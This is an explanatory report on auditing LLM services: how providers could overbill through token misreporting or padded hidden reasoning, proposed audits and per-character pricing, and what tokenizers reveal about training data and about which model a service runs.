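Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often this happens. They asked models to translate, spell-check and rephrase short Wikipedia texts, sent each request 100 times, and looked for character-for-character identical answers with different token counts. In one example, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German translation of a sentence using 26 tokens one time and 28 another, so the 28-token version would have cost 7.7 percent more.

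The models included closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For German, every model except Gemini produced identical answers with different token counts in at least one of the three tasks, and the longest version had up to 15 percent more tokens than the shortest. Identical answers had different token counts more often in less widely used languages. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7 percent of the requests to one GPT-5 model produced identical answers at different prices.

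These differences don't necessarily cancel out in a long text, because a model that wrote a word with unusual tokens typically used the same tokens each time it repeated the word.

A customer with the official tokenizer can still find evidence of large, consistent overcounting. A difference of two tokens in one answer means little, but if a provider reported 20 percent more tokens than the official tokenizer produced across thousands of English answers, honest variation would probably not explain the gap.

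Chatzi and colleagues propose removing the variation with a method they call canonical generation. At each step, the model may choose only tokens that keep the text in its standard segmentation. In their tests, this had little effect on answer quality or generation time. If a provider adopted the method and published its tokenizer, customers could calculate the exact count for any visible answer.

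### Why a provider could profit from misreporting

Artola Velasco and colleagues analyse the situation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the customer) pays another (the provider) to do work that it cannot fully observe. The model generates a sequence of tokens, and the provider reports a sequence that spells the same text but may be longer. The provider's profit is:

profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the real tokens − cost of finding a false report

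The customer cares only about the text, so a false report doesn't make the answer less useful.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to generate them. If it answers "Damascus" a million times and correctly reports two tokens per answer, it earns $20 and spends $12, for a profit of $8. If it reports four tokens per answer instead, it earns $40 and still spends $12, for a profit of $28. Splitting tokens at random takes almost no computation, so the false report adds almost nothing to the provider's costs.

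Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20 percent below an honest rival's and report 25 percent more tokens. It would earn the same amount per answer as the rival (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and attract customers with the lower advertised price.

Misreporting is a realistic possibility, even though a provider that did it would break its contract and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have taken such risks, for example by falsifying car emissions data, and that many small providers have less reputation to lose. Neither this argument nor their experiments, which used simulated providers, are evidence that any real provider misreports.

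### Would more transparency prevent it?

A provider could make false reports easier to spot by disclosing the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which limits the model to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.95, for example, the model never picks the least likely tokens, which together have a probability of up to 5 percent. If a reported segmentation contained one of those tokens, the customer would know the model could not have generated it.

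A dishonest provider would then want the longest segmentation that still looks plausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly for every long text. They show that a fast method would also solve the Hamiltonian path problem, the hard problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once.

This is weaker protection than it sounds. The proof concerns the longest possible segmentation, but a provider can profit from any that is longer than the real one. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model:

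| p | Extra tokens billed, at most | Extra profit after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% | more than 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | up to 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.28% | up to 0.4% |

Transparency therefore helps a lot, even though it doesn't remove the incentive to overcharge. The provider could double the count for "Damascus" without transparency, but the program could add less than 2 percent with it when p was 0.95. The model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was also set high, at 1.3. The program worked at temperatures above 1.0, which are common for creative writing, so the figures are probably too high for ordinary use.

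The customer would also need to trust the probabilities, which the provider could falsify. Even honest providers have a reason to keep them secret, because competitors could use them to learn how a model works.

### Paying per character

Artola Velasco and colleagues argue for changing the pricing rule instead. They call a rule incentive-compatible if a provider can never earn more by misreporting the tokens. This requires every way of splitting the same text into tokens to cost the same, so "Dam" plus "ascus" must cost as much as the eight single letters of "Damascus". They prove that any incentive-compatible rule that adds up token prices must charge by the character.

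The rule could set a different price for each character or the same price for all of them. If the price is the same, customers could check the bill for a visible answer with a character counter, without knowing anything about the tokenizer.

A provider can set a price per character by multiplying its current price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its answers. At $10 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, that comes to $2.50 per million characters. The provider's average profit margin would stay about the same, but its profit on individual answers would vary because its costs would still depend on the number of tokens.

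Suppose again that a million tokens cost $6 to generate:

| Characters per token | Revenue from a million tokens | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.50 | $6.50 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | −$1.00 |

In an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that 92 to 94 percent of answers would remain profitable if providers charged per character, depending on the provider's original margin. The unprofitable answers had unusually few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do. Charging per character would therefore shift some of the extra cost of those languages from customers to providers. Providers might respond by building better tokenizers for those languages, but they might also charge more for characters in some scripts or become less willing to serve those languages.

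Providers that publish their tokenizers could instead charge for the number of tokens in the standard segmentation of the answer, whatever tokens the model actually used. Every copy of a text would then also have the same price, which customers could calculate themselves. This pricing method doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only rules that add up the prices of the reported tokens.

Neither method stops a provider from making its model write longer answers, and neither makes a bill for hidden reasoning checkable.

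### A statistical test for reported counts

If providers keep charging per token, an auditor with enough access could test whether a provider's token counts are too high on average. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes such a test for an auditor who has the text of each answer and the model's next-token probabilities.

For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write that exact text. This involves running the model repeatedly while allowing only tokens that spell out the text, then correcting for the effect of the restriction on the probabilities. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count to get the excess, E, and updates a running score that starts at 1:

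new score = old score × (1 + λE)

Here λ is a small number that determines how strongly each answer affects the score. For an honest provider, the excess is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the score does not tend to rise. For a provider that overreports, the score tends to grow exponentially. The auditor flags the provider if the score exceeds 20. An honest provider's score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching this level, however long the audit lasts.

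For Llama-3.2-1B, λ was 0.07. If every answer had exactly one token too many, the score would grow by 7 percent with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16 answers. Real answers vary, so the test can take longer. In experiments with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the test caught simulated dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest provider in 150 repeated audits.

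The main obstacle is getting the probabilities. Anyone can obtain them for an open-weight model by running it, but the provider of a closed model would have to grant special access. Artola Velasco and colleagues leave open whether an auditor with only the tokenizer could run a useful test. To audit hidden reasoning, the auditor would also need the full reasoning text.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

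Providers may want to hide a model's reasoning because it can be long and confusing, and because competitors could use it to train similar models. But *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing model providers, points out that someone who sees only the answer cannot detect a false token count, because misreporting the count does not change the answer.

The amounts can be large. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang and colleagues estimate that hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60 percent of this, so overstating the hidden tokens by 30 percent could have added more than $12,000.

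Models differ greatly in how much they reason, so a high token count is not suspicious in itself. Playcode asked several models for the same drawing at their highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5 used 42,560 output tokens, including reasoning, and Fable 5.1 used 99,072. A customer who saw only the bills could not tell whether the newer model had really generated more than twice as many tokens.

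Sun and colleagues propose an audit called CoIn, in which the provider commits to its hidden reasoning before anyone checks it. It works in four steps:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. It uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines the embeddings in a hash tree. A hash is a short code that changes if the data behind it changes, and the tree reduces all of them to a single code. The provider sends this code to the auditor and can no longer alter the reasoning without being caught.
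3. If a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a sample of the embeddings and checks them against the code.
4. Two small AI models then judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the sample fails, the auditor checks more blocks.

In tests on reasoning from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated records on average when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. It detected only 40.1 percent when the share of fabricated tokens was 10 percent. The relevance check also rejected about 12 percent of genuine reasoning, partly because such reasoning includes ideas unrelated to the final answer. An honest provider that fails the audit as a whole might have to reveal the model's reasoning to clear itself.

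CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation for every audited request, and it exposes some of what the provider wants to hide. With 256-token blocks, audits of honest records revealed the embeddings of 38 percent of the blocks on average. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasoning from such data and recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

PALACE, an audit that Wang and colleagues propose, uses a language model to predict how many reasoning tokens a request should have taken, based on the question and the visible answer. The auditor flags a bill if the reported count is too far from the prediction. The provider doesn't have to take part in each audit, but it must supply examples of questions, answers and complete reasoning from its own model to train the predictor.

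PALACE's predictions are rough. Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 33 percent of the true number, and 63.8 percent of predictions were correct in one of their best results for mathematics. For the o4-mini request with 2,624 hidden tokens, a "correct" prediction could be anywhere from about 1,760 to 3,490. PALACE therefore cannot settle a dispute over a single bill, and is better suited to comparing totals over many requests, where errors in both directions partly cancel out.

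| Audit | What it checks | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether sampled reasoning matches an earlier commitment and seems relevant | Hash tree and embeddings for each audited request |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | Examples of the model's complete reasoning |
| Statistical test | Whether counts are too high on average for the same text | Full text and next-token probabilities |

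*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) found that inflated counts can pass all three audits because the provider supplies the evidence the auditor examines.

### An audit of 15 services

A provider can also inflate a bill without misreporting anything, by secretly making the model write longer answers. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test for this that needs no help from the provider. The test assumes that the reported counts are accurate and that customers can see all the output they pay for, so it doesn't test for false counts or padded hidden reasoning.

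The auditor asks each question twice, once normally and once with an added request for a longer answer. An ordinary model should write much more the second time. If the provider is already making the model write at length, the added request should have less effect. Each question gets a score based on the change:

| Normal answer | With a request for more | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 500 tokens | +150% | 0 |
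| 200 tokens | 280 tokens | +40% | 1 |
| 200 tokens | 190 tokens | −5% | 2 |

An increase of up to about 60 percent scores 1, and no increase scores 2. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds the three highest scores, and flags the service if the total is at least 3. Using only the highest scores helps catch providers that manipulate just some of their answers.

Chen and colleagues first tried the test on four open-weight models, using five ways of lengthening the answers. The detection rate averaged 85.1 percent across providers that manipulated anywhere from none to all of their answers. The false alarm rate averaged below 2 percent whether the model had no standing instructions, a general instruction to be helpful, or a safety instruction. The worst case was 7.3 percent, for Qwen3-32B with the instruction to be helpful. The manipulations made answers at least ten times as long on average,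 so these results are little guide to how well the test would detect a provider that adds only 20 percent.

They then tested 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI's models and flagged 7. If the false-alarm rate were really 2 percent, 15 honest services would produce only 0.3 alarms on average, so seven would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But Chen and colleagues measured that rate on other models, and their results give some reason to doubt that it applies here:

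- None of the four services that offered GPT-4o mini were flagged, and all four scored 0. Of the ten that offered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, seven were. The newer models may simply respond less to a request for a longer answer.
- Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, the lowest score that triggers an alarm. One question with no increase and another with a small increase are enough to reach it.
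- If the token counts for the newer models included hidden reasoning, a longer visible answer would change the total by a smaller percentage, which would raise the score.

There is also some evidence that the services really differ. Of the two that offered GPT-5.6 Luna, one scored 3 and the other 0. Running the same test many times on OpenAI's own service would show how the models normally respond.

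Even a real difference would not prove fraud. A service might add an instruction to be thorough because it believes customers prefer detailed answers. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases the billed output, whatever its purpose. A service might also run a different model from the one it advertises. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues keep the services anonymous and describe an alarm as grounds for further investigation.

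Customers can limit their losses by capping tokens or spending, but they can't use these caps to detect whether a provider has inflated the bill.

### Evidence that the provider doesn't control

A stronger audit would connect the bill to a record that the provider cannot make up or change. A signed receipt for each request is part of the solution. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes TokenProv, a system that links every token charge to the customer's signed authorisation and to authenticated evidence of the call. In tests with five models, it added 54 to 66 milliseconds of online processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks.

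Receipts should be particularly useful with gateways, because a gateway could not change a count that the original provider had signed. But the system's guarantee depends on the authenticated evidence being correct. A signature proves only who reported a count, so it would not expose a false count signed by the original provider.

Attested hardware could count the tokens independently. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a known program and signs the result so that outsiders can verify which program ran. Hoque and colleagues suggest using one as a meter that counts the tokens and issues a receipt for the request. For visible output, this would settle which way of splitting the text into tokens the customer should pay for. For hidden reasoning, the model itself would have to run in the protected environment, because a meter alone cannot show that the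 tokens came from the model's work on that request. Customers would also have to trust the company that made the hardware.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid that dependence on the hardware maker. The provider would publish a commitment to its model, similar to the single code in CoIn, and then prove mathematically that this model had produced the output and the reasoning. The proof need not reveal the model or the reasoning. *IMMACULATE* takes this general approach, known as verifiable computation, and aims to keep the model confidential and avoid falsely accusing honest providers. But proving every step of a large model's computation can take far more work than the computation itself.

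A third party could also run the request again. For an open-weight model, customers can do this themselves on rented hardware. An exact repeat needs the same settings and random numbers, and even then small differences between processors can change a token and everything after it. But an auditor who ran a few hundred requests several times each could compare the average number of reasoning tokens with the average billed. For a closed model, the provider would have to give a trusted third party a copy of the model or supervised access to run it.

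Hoque and colleagues discuss these methods as possible defences but have not built them. They say two problems remain open: the cost of using the methods at scale and the need to trust hardware makers.

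## What does a tokenizer reveal about training data?

An auditor with the complete tokenizer file can estimate fairly precisely how much of the tokenizer's training text was code and how much was in each language. The file can also provide evidence that the text included a particular source, but it can rarely show that a source was absent. These findings apply to the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the text used to train the model. With token counts alone, an auditor can make only rough estimates.

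### Working backwards from the merge list

Each entry in a BPE merge list shows which pair of tokens was more common than all the others at that step. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these comparisons to estimate the make-up of the training text. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon and a line break. That pair must have been the most common in the text after the first 51 merges, which is hard to explain unless the text included a lot of code.

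Take an invented case in which the text is a mixture of English and Python, and the auditor wants to know the share of Python, x. The auditor collects a sample of each and counts how often certain pairs occur per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Python | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| space + space | 2 | 50 | 2 + 48x |
| t + h | 30 | 10 | 30 − 20x |
| i + n | 20 | 12 | 20 − 8x |
| double space + double space | 1 | 25 | 1 + 24x |

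The last pair exists only after the tokenizer has joined single spaces into double ones. Suppose the merge list begins with space + space, then t + h, then double space + double space. Each merge limits the possible values of x:

| Merge | Comparison | Share of Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | space + space beat t + h: 2 + 48x ≥ 30 − 20x | at least 41% |
| 2 | t + h beat double space + double space: 30 − 20x ≥ 1 + 24x | at most 66% |
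| 3 | double space + double space beat i + n: 1 + 24x ≥ 20 − 8x | at least 59% |

Python therefore makes up between 59 and 66 percent of the text. The other comparisons give weaker limits, but later merges would narrow the range.

For real tokenizers, Hayase and colleagues used up to 30,000 merges and 116 categories of text. Each merge gives one inequality for every pair that was not chosen at that step. Finding category shares that satisfy all these simple inequalities is a standard type of problem called a linear programme.

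The auditor's samples are never identical to the original training text, so it may be impossible to satisfy every inequality. The method therefore looks for the shares that make the total violation as small as possible. The full problem can have tens of billions of inequalities, so the program starts with a few, solves for the shares, adds the inequalities that this solution violates, and repeats. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

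### Accuracy on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves, using random mixtures with known shares. They ran 100 trials for each type of mixture and compared the method with simpler ones. These are the typical errors, converted from their results into percentage points:

| Mixture | Random guess | Bytes per token | Merge list |
|---|---|---|---|
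| 10 languages | 12 | 7 | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 sources, such as books, web pages and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

A tokenizer usually needs fewer tokens for the kinds of text it learned from, and the bytes-per-token method relies on this. An auditor could try the method on Claude because it requires only token counts. But with ten languages, the average share is 10 percent, so an error of 7 percentage points leaves little more than a rough ranking of the languages.

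Hayase and colleagues obtained the merge-list results under favourable conditions, because their samples came from the same collections as the training text. When they counted pairs in Wikipedia articles for tokenizers trained on web pages, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points. It was about 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as those of Llama and Gemma do. Even with these errors, the method can distinguish a tokenizer trained on 3 percent non-English text from one trained on 39 percent.

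### What the method found in commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 63% code, 3% non-English |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English, 4% other languages |
| Mistral NeMo | 47% non-English |
| Llama 3, merges added by Meta | 48% non-English, 30% code |

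Several results match what the developers had said. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English. Meta had said that Llama's Wikipedia text covered 20 languages in Latin or Cyrillic script. The method attributed 95.7 percent of the tokenizer's text to those languages and code, and none to Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

The estimates for books are less convincing. The method estimated that books made up 7 to 26 percent of every tokenizer's training text, including 15 percent for GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI had collected from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI did find some books in that text, and Hayase and colleagues suggest there were more than it realised. Alternatively, their sample of web pages may have differed from OpenAI's, so that the method counted well-edited web pages as books. Sources of English text were also the hardest to separate in the controlled tests.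 The estimates for languages and code are therefore more trustworthy.

Some merges don't reflect the developer's text. Gemma's first 1,395 merges are runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces, which Google seems to have added by hand. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 that Meta had added. An auditor who used the whole list would have attributed OpenAI's preference for code to Meta.

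Hayase and colleagues think Anthropic probably built a new tokenizer for Claude 3 because other languages made up only a small share of the old tokenizer's training text. Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as better in those languages.

### Why a reconstructed vocabulary is not enough

The method needs the merges in order. An auditor can work them out from a published vocabulary if it lists tokens in the order BPE created them. Providers can't easily hide the order by shuffling the merges, because the tokenizer would then split words in ways the model had not learned and could never produce some of its tokens.

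Unofficial tokenizers built from counts have no such order. A count can show that a string is a single token, but not whether it was the 500th or the 50,000th that the tokenizer learned. Sorting ctoc's tokens by how common they are in some other collection of text would describe that collection instead of Anthropic's. Land's measurements suggest that Claude's tokenizer splits text into as few tokens as possible and may not use a merge list at all, so there may be no merge order to recover.

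### When the tokenizer and the model learned from different text

Providers build the tokenizer before they train the model and often use it for several later models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama, Gemini, Nemotron and DeepSeek among the models whose developers say they trained the tokenizer and the model on the same material. But in some well-documented cases, the texts differed.

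A tokenizer may not reflect the data its model was trained on, most clearly when the developer uses somebody else's tokenizer. ChatGLM, a Chinese model family, has used OpenAI's, so its vocabulary reflects text that OpenAI chose. OLMo and DCLM, two open projects, use the tokenizer that EleutherAI trained for GPT-NeoX. Sharing is common among open models. Of the 58 models that Chelombitko and colleagues studied, 14 had Mistral's tokenizer, though many of these were modified versions of Mistral's own models.

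OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a model and its tokenizer can learn from different text even when both come from the same company. Their tokenizer is an extended version of GPT-4o's, which OpenAI published in May 2024. The model card, *gpt-oss*, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the models must have learned from some text that the tokenizer did not. The mix of languages is weaker evidence of a difference. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the models' training text as "mostly English", with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, while GPT-4o's tokenizer learned from text that was about 39 percent non-English. Both descriptions could just about fit the same collection, since "mostly" could mean 61 percent.

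A developer may also deliberately train the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model. Meta reported that a little over 5 percent of Llama 3's training data was high-quality text in languages other than English, while such text made up almost half of the data behind its additional merges. This makes sense if Meta wanted to improve the tokenizer for languages that the copied merges covered badly. But an auditor who assumed that the model's training data had the same language shares as the tokenizer's would overestimate the non-English share about ninefold.

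### Tokens that the model hardly saw

Under-trained tokens are a direct sign that the tokenizer's training text differed from the model's. They must have been frequent in the tokenizer's text to enter the vocabulary, but the model rarely saw them in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in OpenAI's older vocabularies that caused models to behave strangely and gave the paper *Fishing for Magikarp* its title.

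With an open-weight model, an auditor can look for these tokens in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each token has its own row of weights, called an embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its row stays near its random starting values or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training method. The auditor can therefore search for rows similar to those of tokens that certainly never appeared, such as reserved places in the vocabulary.

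The auditor then checks the candidates by asking the model to repeat them. *Fishing for Magikarp* used this combination of weights and prompts on many models and found far more under-trained tokens in OLMo than in GPT-NeoX. Both models have the same tokenizer, so the difference must come from how the developers trained them, most likely from the text they used.

Auditors can't inspect the weights of a closed model such as Claude 2.1. They can only prompt it to repeat tokens, and they need the vocabulary to know which tokens to test. A failed repetition is weaker evidence that a token was rare in training than the weights would provide, because the model may also refuse to repeat a string or make a mistake. A single success doesn't show that the token was common in training either.

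An open-weight model from the same company can help auditors study a closed one. GPT-5 has the same ordinary tokens as gpt-oss, so auditors can look for unusual tokens in gpt-oss's weights and then test them on GPT-5, as *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* did. About 936 tokens had very small embeddings, which suggests that gpt-oss never saw them. The method picked out reserved tokens and a byte that can't occur in valid UTF-8 text, as it should.

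The author also asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam that apparently means "people".

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI's o200k_base vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that such phrases made up over 40 percent of the vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters, the highest share among 24 models. Many of the phrases look harmless, so the researchers gave search results for them to the language model that labeled the tokens.

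They also tried to estimate how common such pages were. Tokens with lower numbers entered the vocabulary earlier, so a token's number gives a rough idea of how frequent the phrase was. The researchers checked their method on C4 and the Pile, two public text collections. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5 percent of the training data.

If that figure refers to all of the data, it is hard to reconcile with the estimates of Hayase and colleagues. The eight most common non-English languages on their list for GPT-4o range from French (2.9 percent) to Hindi (1.4 percent). Chinese isn't among them, so its share should be below 1.4 percent. If pages were about equally long, pages related to a single performer would account for more than a third of the Chinese text. Spam pages may be shorter than average, but at least one of the two estimates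 is probably wrong.

A token's frequency also doesn't show how many pages it came from. *Fishing for Magikarp* traced some under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to single documents. A string can get its own token if one document repeats it often enough. Some phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary may come from a few websites that repeated them on every page.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* tested whether the models themselves learned from this spam. It picked about 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings, many of them spam, and asked GPT-5 four times what each one meant. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

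The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5 saw those tokens in training, because the model receives each phrase as one number and can't work out the meaning from the characters. The wrong answers suggest that OpenAI removed much of the spam after building the tokenizer, although GPT-5 may have seen some of those tokens too rarely to learn them. Four attempts is a small sample. One phrase is on the list twice, perhaps because two tokens differ only by a space. GPT-5 was right at least twice for one and never for the other.

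The test doesn't show where the phrases came from. GPT-5 may have been trained on the websites themselves, but some of the phrases also appear on GitHub in lists of words for content filters to block. Models recognised a token more often if it had more search results on GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). This could mean that GitHub was the source, or only that those phrases are more common everywhere.

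### Testing for a particular source

A publisher may want to know whether a company trained a model on its website. Researchers call this kind of question membership inference and usually study the model's output to answer it. Tong and colleagues were the first to use the tokenizer instead. Researchers can train a realistic tokenizer themselves in a couple of minutes, so they can know exactly which websites it was trained on.

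Rare strings in a tokenizer's vocabulary can reveal which sources were in its training data. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token. The word "the" will always have enough, so its presence in the vocabulary isn't evidence that any one website was included. But suppose a forum member's username occurs 400 times on the forum and 700 times in the rest of the text. It has 1,100 occurrences with the forum and 700 without it, so it becomes a token only if the developer included the forum.

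Tong and colleagues give the example of "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's vocabularies that comes from a Reddit user's name. This is evidence that OpenAI used text from Reddit, but the name could also have come from a site that copied Reddit's pages.

They took 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the websites, and tried to identify which websites were in that half. Most of their tests use shadow tokenizers, which the auditor trains on similar text with and without the website being tested. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) later introduced a stronger test on the same benchmark. It measures how much of a website's text consists of tokens that few shadow tokenizers have, then compares this with the amount expected if the website had not been in the training text.

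The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random website from the training text than to a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for tokenizers with 200,000 tokens, about the size of OpenAI's current one:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of merge order | 0.495 |
| Bytes per token | 0.509 |
| Estimated token frequencies | 0.740 |
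| Overlap of distinctive tokens | 0.771 |
| Share of rare tokens (Jain and colleagues) | 0.875 |

Merge order is very useful for estimating how much of the training data is in each language, but useless for detecting a single website. One website is too small to change the order of most merges, though it can add a few rare strings to the vocabulary. The bytes-per-token test, the only one that works with token counts alone, is no better than guessing.

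The tests work better on larger websites and with larger vocabularies, which have room for more rare strings. The overlap test reached an AUC of 0.882 on websites with 800 to 1,200 pages. Jain and colleagues' test had an AUC of only 0.750 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens.

An AUC of 0.875 is far from proof in an individual case. When Jain and colleagues set their test to flag only 1 percent of the websites outside the training text, it flagged 36.8 percent of those inside. If an auditor tested 1,000 websites and the developer had used half of them, the test would flag 184 correctly and 5 by mistake. If the developer had used only 10, it would flag about 4 correctly and about 10 by mistake. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence for a website that the developer had no particular reason to use.

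The tests would probably also be weaker on commercial tokenizers. Tong and colleagues could not try their tests on any, because nobody outside the companies knows the right answers. The tokenizers they used matched commercial ones in vocabulary size and encoding efficiency, but each website in the benchmark made up about one part in 2,000 of the training text. A company may use far more text. If the rest of the text in the forum example were 100 times larger, a string might need 100,000 occurrences to become a token. The username would have 70,000 without the forum and 70,400 with it, so it would not become a token in either case. An auditor also has to train the shadow tokenizers in the same way as the company and on similar text, which requires guessing some of the company's methods.

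Companies can weaken the tests somewhat by deleting rare tokens. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text and adapted their test, the AUC was still about 0.76. They had to delete about 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary, to lower it to 0.59. Randomising the merge order made little difference, as one would expect if the order contains no evidence of membership.

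### Which claims each level of access supports

These are the claims that an auditor can support about the tokenizer's training text:

| Access | Language and code shares | Presence of a source | Absence of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and data | Direct measurement | Direct search | Only if the text is complete |
| File only | Good estimates | Evidence from rare tokens, but rarely proof | Only for something as large as a language |
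| Count only | Rough ranking | Checks of individual strings | No |
| Bill only | As for count only, but each test costs money | As for count only, but each test costs money | No |

An auditor who has both the tokenizer file and the disclosed training text still can't be certain that the text is complete. If a new tokenizer trained on that text has the same merge list, the provider disclosed the right text or something very close to it. But the provider could have removed a small website first, and this wouldn't change the merge list if none of the website's strings were close to the frequency cutoff for becoming tokens.

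With only the tokenizer file, it is much harder to show that something was absent from the tokenizer's training text than that it was present. Llama's tokenizer has so few traces of Chinese that its training text can't have included much Chinese. But a newspaper written in ordinary English might leave no trace even if it was included, because all of its common words would be in the vocabulary anyway.

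An auditor with count-only access could learn more than the poor result of the bytes-per-token test suggests. A publisher could choose strings that are frequent on its own website and rare elsewhere, such as the names of its columns, and use Anthropic's endpoint to check whether Claude's tokenizer has single tokens for them. Several matches would give the publisher reason to suspect that the tokenizer was trained on its website, especially if similar strings from comparable websites did not match. Neither paper tested this approach, and a publisher could not train realistic shadow tokenizers without knowing how Anthropic builds its own. ctoc's vocabulary would not work for this check, because it comes mostly from other companies' lists and would rarely include such strings.

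To support a claim about the model's training data, the auditor needs evidence beyond the tokenizer, such as a statement from the provider that the tokenizer and the model learned from the same text. Otherwise, the auditor can test the model on the tokens in question. If GPT-5 translates phrases correctly, that is better evidence of what it learned from than finding the same phrases in its vocabulary.

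## Can a tokenizer show which model is behind a service?

Token counts can show that two services probably use the same tokenizer, which is often enough to identify a model's family. They can't identify the exact model, because related models usually share a tokenizer and unrelated ones sometimes do. Counts that don't match are good evidence that a service isn't running a particular model, as long as the service reports them honestly.

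In *Qtok*, Chelombitko and colleagues write that many developers modify somebody else's model and present it as entirely new, and that the way the model splits certain words often reveals the original. They don't test this, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer who trains an existing model further will normally keep its tokenizer.

### How the test works

The auditor looks for strings that the candidate tokenizers split differently. Take two published ones, Gemma 3's and OpenAI's o200k_base, which the open-weight gpt-oss models also use in an extended form. Gemma 3's makes every digit a token, while o200k_base groups digits in threes. Suppose a company says it built its own model, and an auditor suspects that it is really a modified Gemma or gpt-oss. The auditor sends two messages, and the service reports 41 and 44 tokens:

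| Message | Digit tokens, Gemma 3 | Digit tokens, o200k_base | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID: 123 | 3 | 1 | 41 |
| ID: 123123123123 | 12 | 4 | 44 |
| Increase | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The message frame is the same both times, so it doesn't affect the increase. An increase of three rules out Gemma 3. It fits both gpt-oss and Llama 3, whose tokenizer has many merges copied from GPT-3.5 and groups digits in the same way. The auditor would need more strings to tell those two apart.

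An auditor can also compare two services directly, without having either tokenizer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, explains why this works. Each reported count is the number of tokens in the frame plus the number in the text. If both services have the same tokenizer and a fixed frame, the text cancels out:

count at service 1 − count at service 2 = frame 1 − frame 2

The difference should therefore be the same for every text. If it varies, the tokenizers differ, one of the frames isn't fixed, or one of the services changes its counts before reporting them.

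A constant difference is convincing only over many texts, some of them long. Services with different tokenizers can report the same total for a short string, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 do for "hello, world".

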